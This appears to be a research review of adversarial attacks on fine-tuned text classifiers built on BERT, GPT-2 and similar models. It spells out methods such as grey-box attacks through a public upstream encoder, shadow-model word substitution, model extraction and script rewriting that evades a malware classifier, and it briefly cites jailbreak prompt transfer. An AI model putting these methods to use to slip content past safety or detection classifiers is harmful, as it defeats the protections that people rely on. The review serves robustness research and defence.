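The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, when an extra round of fine-tuning comes before fine-tuning on the target task. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which ASR rose. Each model has 12 comparisons, from six ordered pairs of tasks, each tested with two attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech | Comparisons with higher ASR |
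|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | +12.2 | +4.6 | +2.5 | 91.7% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | +2.8 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | +9.2 | +9.7 | +3.8 | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | −4.0 | +11.9 | +4.3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | +8.1 | +5.7 | +0.9 | 83.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | +3.9 | +9.5 | +1.0 | 91.7% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 | 50.0% |
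| GPT-2-xl (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | +4.2 | +2.0 | +1.7 | 75.0% |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | +3.6 | −9.0 | +7.3 | 58.3% |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | +0.5 | −7.8 | +3.6 | 41.7% |

ASR rose in 88 of the 120 comparisons, and by an average of 3.2 points across all of them. This is better evidence of a real effect than the larger rise among the Hugging Face pairs, but the 120 comparisons are not independent. Both attacks target the same classifiers, and the two longer routes to each task share one direct model as their baseline. The accuracies of the seven smaller models are all multiples of 1/600, so the researchers probably attacked 600 texts per task. With samples that small, chance alone can move a single comparison by about six points, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

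Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both rose in 18 of the 30 cases in the table, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement each time. A higher ASR did not always mean lower accuracy under attack. GPT-2-medium became easier to attack on gender bias, but its accuracy under attack stayed at about 41 per cent because its clean accuracy rose from 74.3 to 80.6 per cent.

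The longer route uses 21 times as many training texts as the direct one, as well as an extra round, so the rise in ASR might come from longer training of any kind rather than from the change of task. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a third group of models trained on 12,600 texts from the target dataset alone. The comparison still matches the choice facing somebody who has 600 labelled texts and must decide which model to start from.

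Robustness also depends on the first task. Gender-bias classifiers first trained on political bias were easier to attack than those first trained on hate speech in 18 of 20 comparisons, and less accurate for nine of the ten models. Political bias was the hardest task for every model, and perhaps what a model learns from it transfers less well. Starting from a classifier trained on a well-matched task may therefore reduce robustness less than the averages suggest.

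### Do larger models lose less?

Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from the extra round, and the averages within each family support this. Over the three tasks, the mean rise was 6.4 points for BERT but 1.6 for BERT-large, and 7.6 for RoBERTa but 4.1 for RoBERTa-large. It was nearly 5 points each for GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, and less than 1 for GPT-2-large.

The individual results are less consistent. RoBERTa-large's ASR rose by 11.9 points on political bias, the largest rise of any model on that task, including its smaller relative. Gemma 2B had the largest rise on hate speech, although only Phi-2 has more parameters. GPT-2-xl did worse than GPT-2-large on all three tasks, but size may not be the reason, because the researchers used LoRA only for the three largest models, which include GPT-2-xl. A smaller rise doesn't mean a safer classifier. Gemma 2B ended with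 the highest average ASR of the ten models, about 57 per cent, because it was already easy to attack when fine-tuned directly.

A second comparison suggests that size gives little protection. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on IMDB film reviews, then attacked both with a gradient-guided search for synonyms. T5 is a language model that gives its answers as text, and Flan-T5 is a version given an extra round of training on more than a thousand tasks. ASR was higher for Flan-T5 by 4.8 points at 60 million parameters, 4.2 at 770 million and 10.5 at 3 billion, but 6.0 points lower at 220 million. The researchers also report a rise of 18.5 points at 11 billion, which is doubtful because the paper elsewhere attributes the same Flan-T5 results to plain T5.

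Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's extra training included data similar to IMDB, which might have made the decisive words easier for an attacker to find. If so, an extra round on a closely related task could harm robustness more than one on a distant task, which is the opposite of the tentative pattern in the gender-bias results. Neither experiment varied task similarity in a controlled way.

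### Three tasks in a row

Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn. They tested it on each task after training on that task and again at the end. They then repeated the sequence with adversarial examples making up 10 per cent of the training data. In the table, each arrow runs from the earlier result to the final one, and the attack is A2T.

| Task | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
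|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Ordinary | 78.1 → 69.9 | 30.6 → 21.6 | 54.3 → 55.0 |
| Political bias | Ordinary | 69.5 → 62.4 | 34.3 → 29.7 | 45.6 → 45.2 |
| Gender bias | Ordinary | 70.9 → 70.6 | 30.5 → 33.1 | 50.3 → 47.3 |
| Hate speech | 10% adversarial | 75.8 → 69.8 | 33.9 → 25.3 | 50.3 → 52.5 |
| Political bias | 10% adversarial | 69.2 → 68.2 | 30.4 → 28.2 | 48.2 → 48.9 |
| Gender bias | 10% adversarial | 68.8 → 68.6 | 29.6 → 26.4 | 48.4 → 50.3 |

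With ordinary data, ASR on hate speech fell by nine points while BERT learned two other tasks, but this doesn't show a gain in robustness. Out of 1,000 texts, BERT at first labelled 781 correctly, and the attack flipped 238 of them. At the end it labelled only 699 correctly, because it had forgotten part of the task. If the 82 texts it lost were all among those 238, the attack would flip 156 of 699, an ASR of 22.3 per cent, which is almost the reported figure. BERT had begun to mislabel its most fragile texts even without an attack, and its accuracy under attack hardly changed.

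Adding adversarial examples to the training data had mixed effects. At the end of the sequence, accuracy under attack was 3.7 points higher on political bias and 3.0 points higher on gender bias than with ordinary data. On hate speech, the first task, it was 2.5 points lower, although the researchers say that early exposure helps the first task most. Differences of this size may be noise. Gender bias was the last training stage, so both tests of that task should have measured the same model, but their attack success rates differ by about three points.

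The supporting figures in the appendix don't look like separate measurements. In the runs with adversarial examples, BERT's ASR is exactly 49.74 points higher under TextFooler than under A2T in all six tests. BERT-large's ASR under A2T is exactly 7.84 points below BERT's in all six. GPT-2-large has identical TextFooler results with and without adversarial examples. The paper doesn't explain these patterns, which don't appear in the data for the main experiment. Until somebody repeats the three-stage sequence, it is more useful as an illustration of how the measures interact than as evidence about adversarial training.

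### Forgetting, and the new head

One explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning would make a classifier easier to attack is that the model forgets some of what it learned in pre-training. Pre-training teaches an encoder, among other things, which words have similar meanings, and this should help a classifier treat a text and its paraphrase alike. Fine-tuning rewards only correct labels on the new task, so nothing preserves this knowledge. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes a model that moves continuously away from its pre-trained state and uses less and less of what it learned there. The paper is mainly about adversarial training, but the same drift should occur without it.

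Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, traced part of the damage to the random classification head. For a head with a single layer W, the gradient of the training error with respect to the encoder's vector h(x) is

Wᵀ(scores(x) − y)

where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. While W is still random, so is the direction in which training pushes h(x), and the encoder changes to suit a head that has not yet learned anything.

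RoBERTa's standard classification head has two randomly initialised layers. With this head and a dataset of yes/no questions, RoBERTa labelled 80.6 per cent of texts correctly before an attack and 28.2 per cent under TextFooler, an attack success rate (ASR) of 65 per cent. Accuracy under attack rose to 37.4 per cent when Raman and colleagues removed the larger layer, and to 37.5 per cent when they fitted a single-layer head to the unchanged encoder before fine-tuning the whole model. Adding a randomly initialised layer back to the second version lowered accuracy under attack to 33.9 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed near 81 per cent throughout, so the best versions had an ASR of about 54 per cent. The pattern was the same on news articles, but the gains were smaller, at about four percentage points.

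They also tried removing the classification head. Instead, the model filled in a blank in a sentence added to the text, much as it had in pre-training, and its accuracy under attack on the yes/no questions reached 42.9 per cent. The advantage disappeared when they started with an untrained RoBERTa, which suggests that the method works by preserving something learned in pre-training.

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference in OPT, a family of generative models. On film reviews, ASR for the smallest version was 31.5 per cent with a classification head and 23.0 per cent when the model answered in words. At 13 billion parameters the gap was only 1.4 points. They attribute the difference to their attack, which finds the best direction for an edit more easily when the model has a head, so the encoder itself may be no less robust.

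Random heads probably matter most in chains where the labels change, because each change adds another random head. They may not explain the results on biased text. Both of Turbal and colleagues' routes start with a random head, but every task has two labels, so the second round could have reused the head from the first. Turbal and colleagues don't report whether it did.

They argue that forgetting should contribute little with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, because the added matrices start out random and contain nothing to forget. ASR rose in 21 of 36 comparisons with LoRA and in 67 of 84 without it, which fits this account. But the models with LoRA were also the largest, and matrices kept from the first round would contain something to forget by the second. Frozen weights can also lose their effect, because LoRA changes a layer's output from W₀x to W₀x + ΔWx, and the added term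 can counteract the original one.

### Inherited circuits and indicator words

Shortcut learning is a different explanation. If one word nearly always accompanies one label in the training data, a model can score well by relying on that word. An attacker then needs to edit very little of the text to change the model's prediction.

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026), who works at Cisco, looked for this inside Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 8B with further training on cybersecurity text. He asked it to judge whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, were malicious, and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its base model, but both seem to descend from the same Llama model and to have received different instruction training.

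On 74 matched pairs of harmless and malicious scripts, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 95.3 per cent of the time. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the classifier had caught, changing how certain commands appeared without changing what the scripts did. Foundation-Sec labelled 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts harmless, and Llama labelled none harmless. All 19 came from groups of rewrites totalling only 26 scripts. Fetterman rightly treats them as local counterexamples, not an estimate of how often such evasion would succeed.

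To find out why, he traced the circuit behind the decision, the small set of components that carry evidence of a malicious script. He copied activations between paired scripts and measured how much the model's answer changed. Replacing the output of four attention heads in one layer of Foundation-Sec removed about 81 per cent of the average margin in favour of "malicious". Llama used the same layer and the same early component, but a more diffuse set of heads. Fine-tuning had therefore concentrated an inherited detector rather than building a new one, and had tied it to indicator words, the usual written forms of commands common in malicious scripts.

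In the missed scripts examined, the inherited heads still responded to the malicious content, but later processing reversed their effect. Another test replaced the indicator words with a neutral average vector. For one family of commands, this raised Foundation-Sec's confidence that the scripts were malicious and lowered Llama's, so the words had opposite effects in the two models. But that family accounted for only four of the 19 misses.

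Part of the difference may simply be that Llama leans towards answering "malicious", which would make it miss fewer disguised scripts and flag more harmless ones. Its errors on the matched pairs were mainly false alarms, and its average margin for malicious scripts was more than twice Foundation-Sec's (8.15 against 3.75). This can't easily explain the reversal inside the network, but comparing the models at the same rate of false alarms would show how much of the gap remains. The study also tested generative models that answer a prompt, which differ from BERT-type classifiers. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. On 43 of the scripts, telling Foundation-Sec to judge the overall purpose raised its misses from 5 to 12.

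### Weak features, with evidence from images

A third account concerns features that are useful for the new task but easy to disturb. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tested 231 fine-tuned image models and measured robustness repeatedly during training. On one dataset with 256 kinds of object, accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps for several methods. Accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 25 per cent near step 400 and then fell to about 10 per cent. Some of the early rise occurred because a model with a new head gets almost everything wrong at first. The later fall is more interesting because clean accuracy did not fall with it.

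They explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose that a classifier adds up d weak clues, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and an average of +η for one label and −η for the other. Its accuracy is Φ(η√d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 99 per cent accuracy requires

η ≥ 2.33 / √d

With 10,000 clues, η only needs to be 0.023. An attacker who shifts every clue by twice that amount makes a text or image of one class look like the other, so a classifier can be both very accurate and very fragile. The researchers argue that fine-tuning k weights lowers the required η to 2.33/√(k + d), and that full fine-tuning therefore encourages reliance on even weaker clues. This step is wrong because it counts reweighted clues as new, independent ones. Doubling every weight, their case of full fine-tuning, doesn't change the sign of the sum, so every label stays the same.

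In their experiments on images, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depended on the fine-tuning method. For each method, they plotted the best combinations of accuracy and robustness reached during training and computed the area under the curve, so a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
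| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | The head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BitFit | Added constants (biases) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | Compressed adapters | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
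| (IA)³ | Vectors that rescale activations | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and that methods which alter the attention layers, such as Compacter, suit harder ones. The table supports this only loosely, because BitFit is within 0.01 of the best score on all three harder datasets, while LoRA and Adapter fall below full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. The ranking also can't safely be applied to text, where an attacker swaps whole words instead of adjusting every pixel slightly.

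### LoRA and full fine-tuning on text

In a direct comparison on text, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference in robustness between fine-tuning with LoRA and without it. They trained three models on IMDB both ways and attacked them with the same synonym search. The attack success rate was 83.1 per cent with LoRA and 83.5 per cent without it for a T5 model of 770 million parameters, 18.6 against 18.5 per cent for one OPT model, and 16.8 against 16.5 per cent for another. Clean accuracy was also within one point in each pair. The choice of starting model mattered far more than the use of LoRA. However, each model received only one round of fine-tuning on the target task, and LoRA's frozen weights might matter more when the upstream model is already robust.

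## How adversarial texts made on an upstream model fool its descendants

A grey-box attacker has access to the public model, f1, but not to the bank's private classifier, f2. The attacker looks for text edits that disrupt f1's encoder. The same edits will disrupt f2 if it has kept enough of that encoder.

### From the public encoder to the private classifier

For example, x might be a sentence about a fall in profits that f2 labels negative. The attacker runs x through the public encoder to get the vector h1(x). Words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so the attacker tries many substitutions and misspellings one at a time, runs each edited version through the encoder, and keeps the edits that move the vector furthest in a direction that seems likely to change f2's label. The attacker then sends the finished text to f2.

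Whether the text works depends on f2's head. Between the labels positive and negative, f2 prefers positive when this margin is above zero:

m(x) = w · h2(x) + c

Here h2 is f2's encoder, w is the head's row of weights for "positive" minus its row for "negative", and c is the difference between the two constants. Let d(x) be the drift that fine-tuning caused in the vector for x, so that h2(x) = h1(x) + d(x). Editing x into x′ then changes the margin by

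m(x′) − m(x) = w · [h1(x′) − h1(x)] + w · [d(x′) − d(x)]

The attacker can compute h1(x′) − h1(x) from the public model alone. They don't know the drift, but if fine-tuning moved the vectors for x and x′ by the same amount, the drift cancels out. Suppose the margin starts at −2.0, the edit adds 3.1 through the public encoder, and the difference in drift subtracts 0.6. The margin rises to 0.5 and the label flips. If longer fine-tuning had increased the amount subtracted to 1.8, the margin would have reached only −0.7 and the attack would have failed.

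The attacker doesn't know w either. A random displacement in 768 dimensions typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6 per cent, of its length along w, so the attacker does better to move the vector towards that of a text with the opposite label, or to train a head of their own on similar data and attack that. If f1 is a finished classifier with the same labels as f2, they can simply attack f1, whose head may be the one that f2 started from.

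### What the two models share

When a fine-tuned model keeps the upstream model's tokenizer, a misspelling that splits a telling word into uninformative pieces does so in both models. The embeddings also stay close to the upstream ones, especially for rare words. Apart from weight decay, fine-tuning changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the training texts, so a word absent from those texts keeps almost exactly its original vector. An attacker can exploit this by choosing unusual synonyms. Fine-tuning also changes the upper layers most, so an edit has much the same effect in the lower layers of both models.

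Both models may also rely on the same unreliable features, such as a name that happened to appear with one label. Inheritance is harder to establish in this case, because the downstream model could have learned to rely on these features from its own training data. If so, an unrelated model trained on the same data would rely on them too.

A new label set weakens transfer because the classifier needs a new direction w to separate its classes. The direction that separates good film reviews from bad ones may be unrelated to the one that separates environmental from social topics. Long retraining increases the model's drift from its upstream version. Changing the tokenizer removes most of the attacker's advantage at once, because each embedding belongs to one token and the developer must replace the embeddings too.

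### Word scores and GloVe

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, describe their study as the first to attack text classifiers through the public model they were built on. Their attacker knows which public model the developer used, but not the layers added on top or the training data. The attacker can send texts to the classifier and read its probabilities, though queries are limited or cost money. The attacker tries to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, such as "real" for a fake news report.

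Most of their experiments use GloVe, a public table that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The classifiers feed these vectors into a small recurrent network. The attack has four steps:

1. Send about 1,000 common words to the classifier, one at a time. A word's score is the probability of the label it favours minus the probability of the other.
2. Train a small "shadow" model on those scores. It starts from the public GloVe vectors and estimates scores for the rest of the vocabulary, which has 43,348 words for the fake-news classifier.
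3. Take a text and rank its words by how strongly they support the correct label.
4. Replace each in turn with whichever of its 20 nearest GloVe neighbours best supports the wrong label, keeping the part of speech and changing at most a fifth of the words.

The attacker sends no further queries while writing the adversarial text. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on IMDB film reviews and 77 per cent on fake-news detection when the classifier was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, the rates were 95 and 80 per cent. The headline figures of 97 and 80 per cent therefore come from different versions of the classifier.

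Some of these successes are probably not adversarial examples, because GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. In one of the paper's examples, a review's complaint about a film's "terrible plot" becomes one about its "unspeakable assassination". In another, "few" laughs become "several", which makes the comment more favourable. Pal and Tople used neither TextFooler's table built for synonyms nor its check on the sentence's meaning.

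They attacked one fake-news classifier that kept the GloVe vectors frozen and another that fine-tuned them. Comparing the results is also a way to test whether the inherited vectors matter.

| Measure (%) | Vectors frozen | Vectors fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow model's accuracy on unqueried words | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Real news changed to "fake" | 75.3 | 89.3 |
| Fake news changed to "real" | 54.1 | 70.5 |
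| Articles labelled correctly by adding up word scores | 85.8 | 97.4 |

Fine-tuning did hide the classifier from the attacker. The shadow model's accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent, not far above the 52.5 per cent it managed for a classifier that had never used GloVe. Yet the attack worked better on the fine-tuned classifier, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it depended mainly on inherited vectors. The last row suggests why. Fine-tuning seems to store the label in individual words, so that a simple sum of word scores gives nearly the same answers as the network, and the attacker has already bought the scores of the commonest words. (The 97.4 per cent is flattering, because at least 3,000 of the 4,000 articles must have come from the training set.)

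Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes a classifier easier to attack. The public model's vectors seem to let the attack use fewer queries and less time, but not to raise its success rate. The attack needed 1,000 queries in total rather than new ones for every text, and took seven seconds per text rather than 43. Its success rate on film reviews was 96.7 per cent, while the best of the published attacks they compare it with, on classifiers built without a public model, reached 97 per cent.

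The attack became harder as the number of labels grew. On newsgroup posts, the average success rate was 75 per cent with six labels and 41 per cent with 20, even though the researchers now allowed 200 or 300 candidate replacements per word. They could get political posts labelled "recreation" every time but "computing" only 3 per cent of the time, because political words have few neighbours among computing words.

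### Shortened and lengthened news reports

The word-score attack did not work on a fake-news classifier built on BERT, which reads words in context, so Pal and Tople tried two cruder attacks.

The length attack consisted of deleting sentences from 100 real and 100 fake reports. As the reports got shorter, accuracy on the real ones fell from about 90 per cent to 12 per cent, while accuracy on the fake ones rose to 100 per cent. The 78 per cent success rate in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point fall in accuracy on the real reports. The ASR as defined here would be about 87 per cent (1 − 12/90).

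The attack is better evidence of dataset bias than of a flaw inherited from BERT. In the training data, 72 per cent of the real reports reached BERT's 512-token limit but only 45 per cent of the fake ones did, so the classifier learned that short reports tend to be fake. BERT's vector does reflect the length of a text, but this becomes a weakness only when a dataset ties length to a label. The attacker also doesn't need BERT's weights to delete sentences. A classifier with no public ancestor would probably have learned the same rule from these reports, while a BERT classifier trained on real and fake reports of equal length probably would not have.

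The sentence attack makes more use of the encoder. The researchers chose one real and one fake report that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and computed the public BERT's vector for each. Among the other reports, 76 per cent of the real ones and 78 per cent of the fake ones had vectors nearer the example of their own kind. The researchers then took 100 short fake reports and added sentences from the real example one by one. The vectors moved towards that of the real example, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 61 per cent, an ASR of 39 per cent.

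This looks like the grey-box mechanism, but the added sentences also made the reports longer, and the classifier had learned to associate long reports with real ones. Length alone could have caused much of the fall. Adding equally long passages from other fake reports would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Fine-tuning and adversarial training as defences

The paper's abstract lists fine-tuning and adversarial training among the defences that fail. Fine-tuning the GloVe vectors could hardly help, because the attack depends on which words the finished classifier relies on, and the attacker finds these by querying it.

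The evidence for BERT is more limited. The main experiments trained the encoder at a learning rate of 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the rate in Hugging Face's example. At that rate, the private encoder stays almost identical to the public one. The only other rate the researchers describe is 0.001, which is 20 times the example's rate. They expect this to make the sentence attack harder, but it also cut clean accuracy from 92 to 70 per cent. The study did not test the rates in between, which most developers use.

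It also did not test adversarial training. Pal and Tople argue that a classifier hardened against some words will still rely on others, and they point to an earlier attack that overcame such training. Their argument is plausible for a defence that covers only a few words, but training against attacks made on the public model itself may still help. *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that it did in speech recognition.

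### Transfer between strangers

Adversarial texts also transfer between classifiers with no common ancestor, so any claim about inheritance has to account for this. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured this transfer among 63 classifiers. Most were recurrent or convolutional networks of various depths that read text as words, characters or both. The rest were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts, picked 500 adversarial texts that had fooled it, and tested them unchanged on the others.

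To find out which differences between classifiers affect transfer, researchers first measured it between two copies of the same classifier trained from different random starting weights. They then changed one property at a time. With news articles and the PWWS attack, changing the tokenization (for example from words to characters) reduced the transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points on average. Changing the architecture reduced it by 19.7, the source of the word vectors by 8.5, and the depth by 6.6. The order was the same on film reviews and under a second attack, a genetic algorithm. But under the second attack no change reduced the rate by more than five points, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the attack.

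Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's tokenization, architecture or depth, and these shared features help an attacker even apart from any similarity in weights. Some of the apparent inheritance between f1 and f2 may therefore come only from their similar design.

Texts made for BERT-type classifiers fooled recurrent and convolutional networks about 35 per cent of the time, while texts made for those networks fooled BERT-type classifiers only 17 to 19 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that most texts made for a recurrent network did not fool BERT. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT spreads its attention over more words, so changing a few of them has less effect. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports that adversarial texts transfer less well in text classification than in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

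Some texts fool nearly every model. Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose small groups of classifiers to attack together, and derived general word-replacement rules from the results. One altered news story, in which "keep tax cuts" became "preserve tax cuts" and "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush", fooled all 63 classifiers. A weakness that recurrent networks share with BERT can't come from BERT's pre-training, and the researchers attribute such cases partly to biases in the training data.

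### Relatives compared with strangers

*Threats to Pre-trained Language Models*, a survey by Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), states that adversarial texts transfer better between models built from the same pre-trained model. It gives no measurement, but two experiments allow a rough estimate.

Some of the classifiers in a study by Yuan and colleagues share a pre-trained component, either a table of word vectors or ELMo, an early encoder whose vectors depend on context. Each of these classifiers builds on the same public component separately, so they are siblings rather than parent and child.

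The other is by He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* Their attacker sends news articles to a private BERT classifier and fine-tunes a public BERT on its outputs to make a copy. The attacker then puts typing errors into the words that most affect the copy's predictions, and sends the altered articles to the private classifier. The researchers tried both sizes of BERT for the private classifier and for the copy. The two sizes were trained separately, so the copy and the private classifier share a public ancestor only when their sizes match.

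The table shows the share of altered texts that fooled the target classifier. All results use the same collection of news articles. "Stranger" means a classifier built on different pre-trained vectors or weights.

| Target built on | Made on a relative (%) | Made on a stranger (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec vectors | 47.2 | 44.5 to 48.9 | −1.7 to +2.7 |
| fastText vectors | 48.8 | 43.4 to 49.3 | −0.5 to +5.4 |
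| GloVe vectors | 50.3 | 38.9 to 44.2 | +6.1 to +11.4 |
| ELMo | 67.9 | 30.0 to 40.8 | +27.1 to +37.9 |
| BERT-base | 47.5 | 37.2 | +10.3 |
| BERT-large | 59.3 | 42.7 | +16.6 |

For the three tables of word vectors, the unrelated classifiers are other word-based ones, including those that started with random vectors. For ELMo, they are all the other classifier types in the study.

Sharing a table of word vectors makes little difference to transfer. For two of the three tables, texts made on an unrelated classifier sometimes transferred better than texts made on one that shared the table. Sharing an encoder seems to matter more, which fits the mechanism, because an encoder determines the vector for a whole text rather than for single words. The difference measured for ELMo is probably larger than the effect of the shared encoder alone, because ELMo classifiers also share an input format, words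 plus characters, that no other group uses.

The BERT comparison is better controlled, because the experiment tested each copy on both targets. Averaging over the two sizes cancels out any general tendency of one copy to produce stronger attacks or of one target to be weaker:

(47.5 + 59.3)/2 − (37.2 + 42.7)/2 ≈ 13 points

Not all of this comes from shared weights, since models with the same ancestor also match in size, and changing the depth alone made Yuan and colleagues' attacks up to 6.6 points less successful. The copies were also trained on the target's answers, which probably helped texts made on a copy with a different ancestor fool the target. Building the copy took 112,000 queries, which would have cost about $112 at Google's prices at the time. An attacker with the public model but no access to f2 would presumably do worse.

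The best available estimate is therefore that a common BERT ancestor raises the replay transfer rate by about ten percentage points, from roughly 40 per cent between unrelated models trained for the same task. The 78.57 per cent that Qin and colleagues report for upstream–downstream pairs isn't comparable with these figures, because they give no rate for unrelated models and may not have measured replay at all.

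### Evidence from images

Image researchers have run far larger tests of the case where the attacker has only the public encoder. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public encoders (called "backbones" in image research) on four datasets. They trained either the whole network or only the new layers at the end. They then attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons.

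They also tried a "backbone attack" that uses no labels and no classifier. It adjusts the pixels of an image x, within a small limit, to make this quantity as large as possible:

1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))

where h is the public encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. In other words, it pushes the image's vector away from its original direction and trusts that the label will change. The researchers report that this worked better than almost all the attacks through related classifiers, much better than a black-box attack, and nearly as well as a white-box attack on the target itself.

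The comparison with the black-box attack means little, because the researchers allowed that attack only ten queries per image and report that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The white-box comparison is more informative, but their success rate, like that of Qin and colleagues, can include errors that the attack did not cause. For classifiers built on one type of backbone, trained by colouring in black-and-white pictures, the average success rates were about 89 per cent on a dataset with ten categories and 98 to 99 per cent on one with a hundred. Random guessing would give error rates of 90 and 99 per cent. Either the attacks reduced these classifiers to guessing or the classifiers were guessing already, and the paper does not include the accuracy on unaltered images that would show which.

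Attacks through related classifiers succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks when the target's developer had trained only the new layers. They were much less effective when the developer had trained all the weights, and it hardly helped the attacker to know the dataset or the number of new layers. The backbone attack reportedly remained effective in both cases.

Other image studies also found that attacks transfer through frozen encoders, but they disagree about full fine-tuning. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports successful attacks through 14 public encoders when users trained only a final linear layer, even if the attacker knew neither the pre-training data nor the users' data. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) has two harder goals, producing a chosen wrong label and surviving fine-tuning. But *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which studies models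 that process images and text together, found that adversarial images made on the base model often failed after full fine-tuning. Most text classifiers are fully fine-tuned, which is the case where the image evidence for transfer is weakest.

The large study by Arakelyan and colleagues can't show how much a common ancestor helps attacks transfer, because every pair of models it compared had one. The researchers conclude that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about the target. But the attacker who knew "everything else" also built their classifiers from the same backbone, so the experiment compares the backbone alone with the backbone plus the training recipe.

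### What an equivalent experiment on text would need

A modest text experiment could avoid these problems. Researchers would start with several public encoders that share a tokenizer and architecture but were trained separately, so that only ancestry differs. They would fine-tune each encoder on the same tasks by training only the head, using LoRA, or training all the weights. Then they would make adversarial texts on the bare public encoder, on a finished upstream classifier, and on a matching classifier from a different ancestor, and test all the texts on the same targets.

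The count should include only texts that both the source and target models labelled correctly before editing, and human judges should check that the edits kept the meaning. The main result is the transfer rate from related models minus the rate from unrelated ones, for each type of fine-tuning and after one, two and three rounds. If the rates were 50 and 40 per cent, about 390 adversarial texts from each source would usually be enough to detect the difference.

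No experiment seems to have tested, as of October 2026, whether adversarial texts made on an upstream model also fool the text classifiers fine-tuned from it. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) still describes transferable attacks on text as underexplored. The nearest recent work, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), studies generative models and prompts that defeat their safety training. It found that prompts made on a model's own pre-trained source transferred to the fine-tuned model significantly better than prompts made on unrelated models. It also cites an earlier study that found transfer from pre-trained to fine-tuned models in text classification, though for adversarial prompts rather than edited texts.

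## Whether robustness trained into the upstream model survives

The publisher of f1 may have trained it to resist attacks, and an analyst who fine-tunes it on financial news would like to keep that resistance. Mathematics can settle the case where the analyst freezes the encoder and trains only a new classification head. Every text then has the same vector as in f1, so an edit to the text moves its vector exactly as far as before.

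### The margin condition for a frozen encoder

Let g(x) be the frozen encoder's vector for a text x, and let w_a and w_b be the new head's rows of weights for labels a and b. The margin m(x) of a over b is defined as before. With the encoder frozen there is no drift, so editing x into x′ changes the margin by

m(x′) − m(x) = (w_a − w_b) · [g(x′) − g(x)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Label b therefore can't overtake label a as long as

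‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ < m(x)

where the double bars denote length. Suppose that the margin is 2.0 and the distance between the two rows of weights is 4. An edit that moves the text's vector by 0.4 can lower the margin by at most 1.6, so the label is safe. An edit that moves it by 0.7 could lower the margin by 2.8, so the label might flip. It would do so only if the vector moved in nearly the worst direction. With more than two labels, the condition must hold for every rival of a.

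Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition. It assumes that the head is linear, but it assumes nothing about how anybody trained the encoder. They also proved a limit on how much an attack can raise the classifier's average error, as measured by a loss function:

L_adv − L ≤ L(W) · C₁ · S + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

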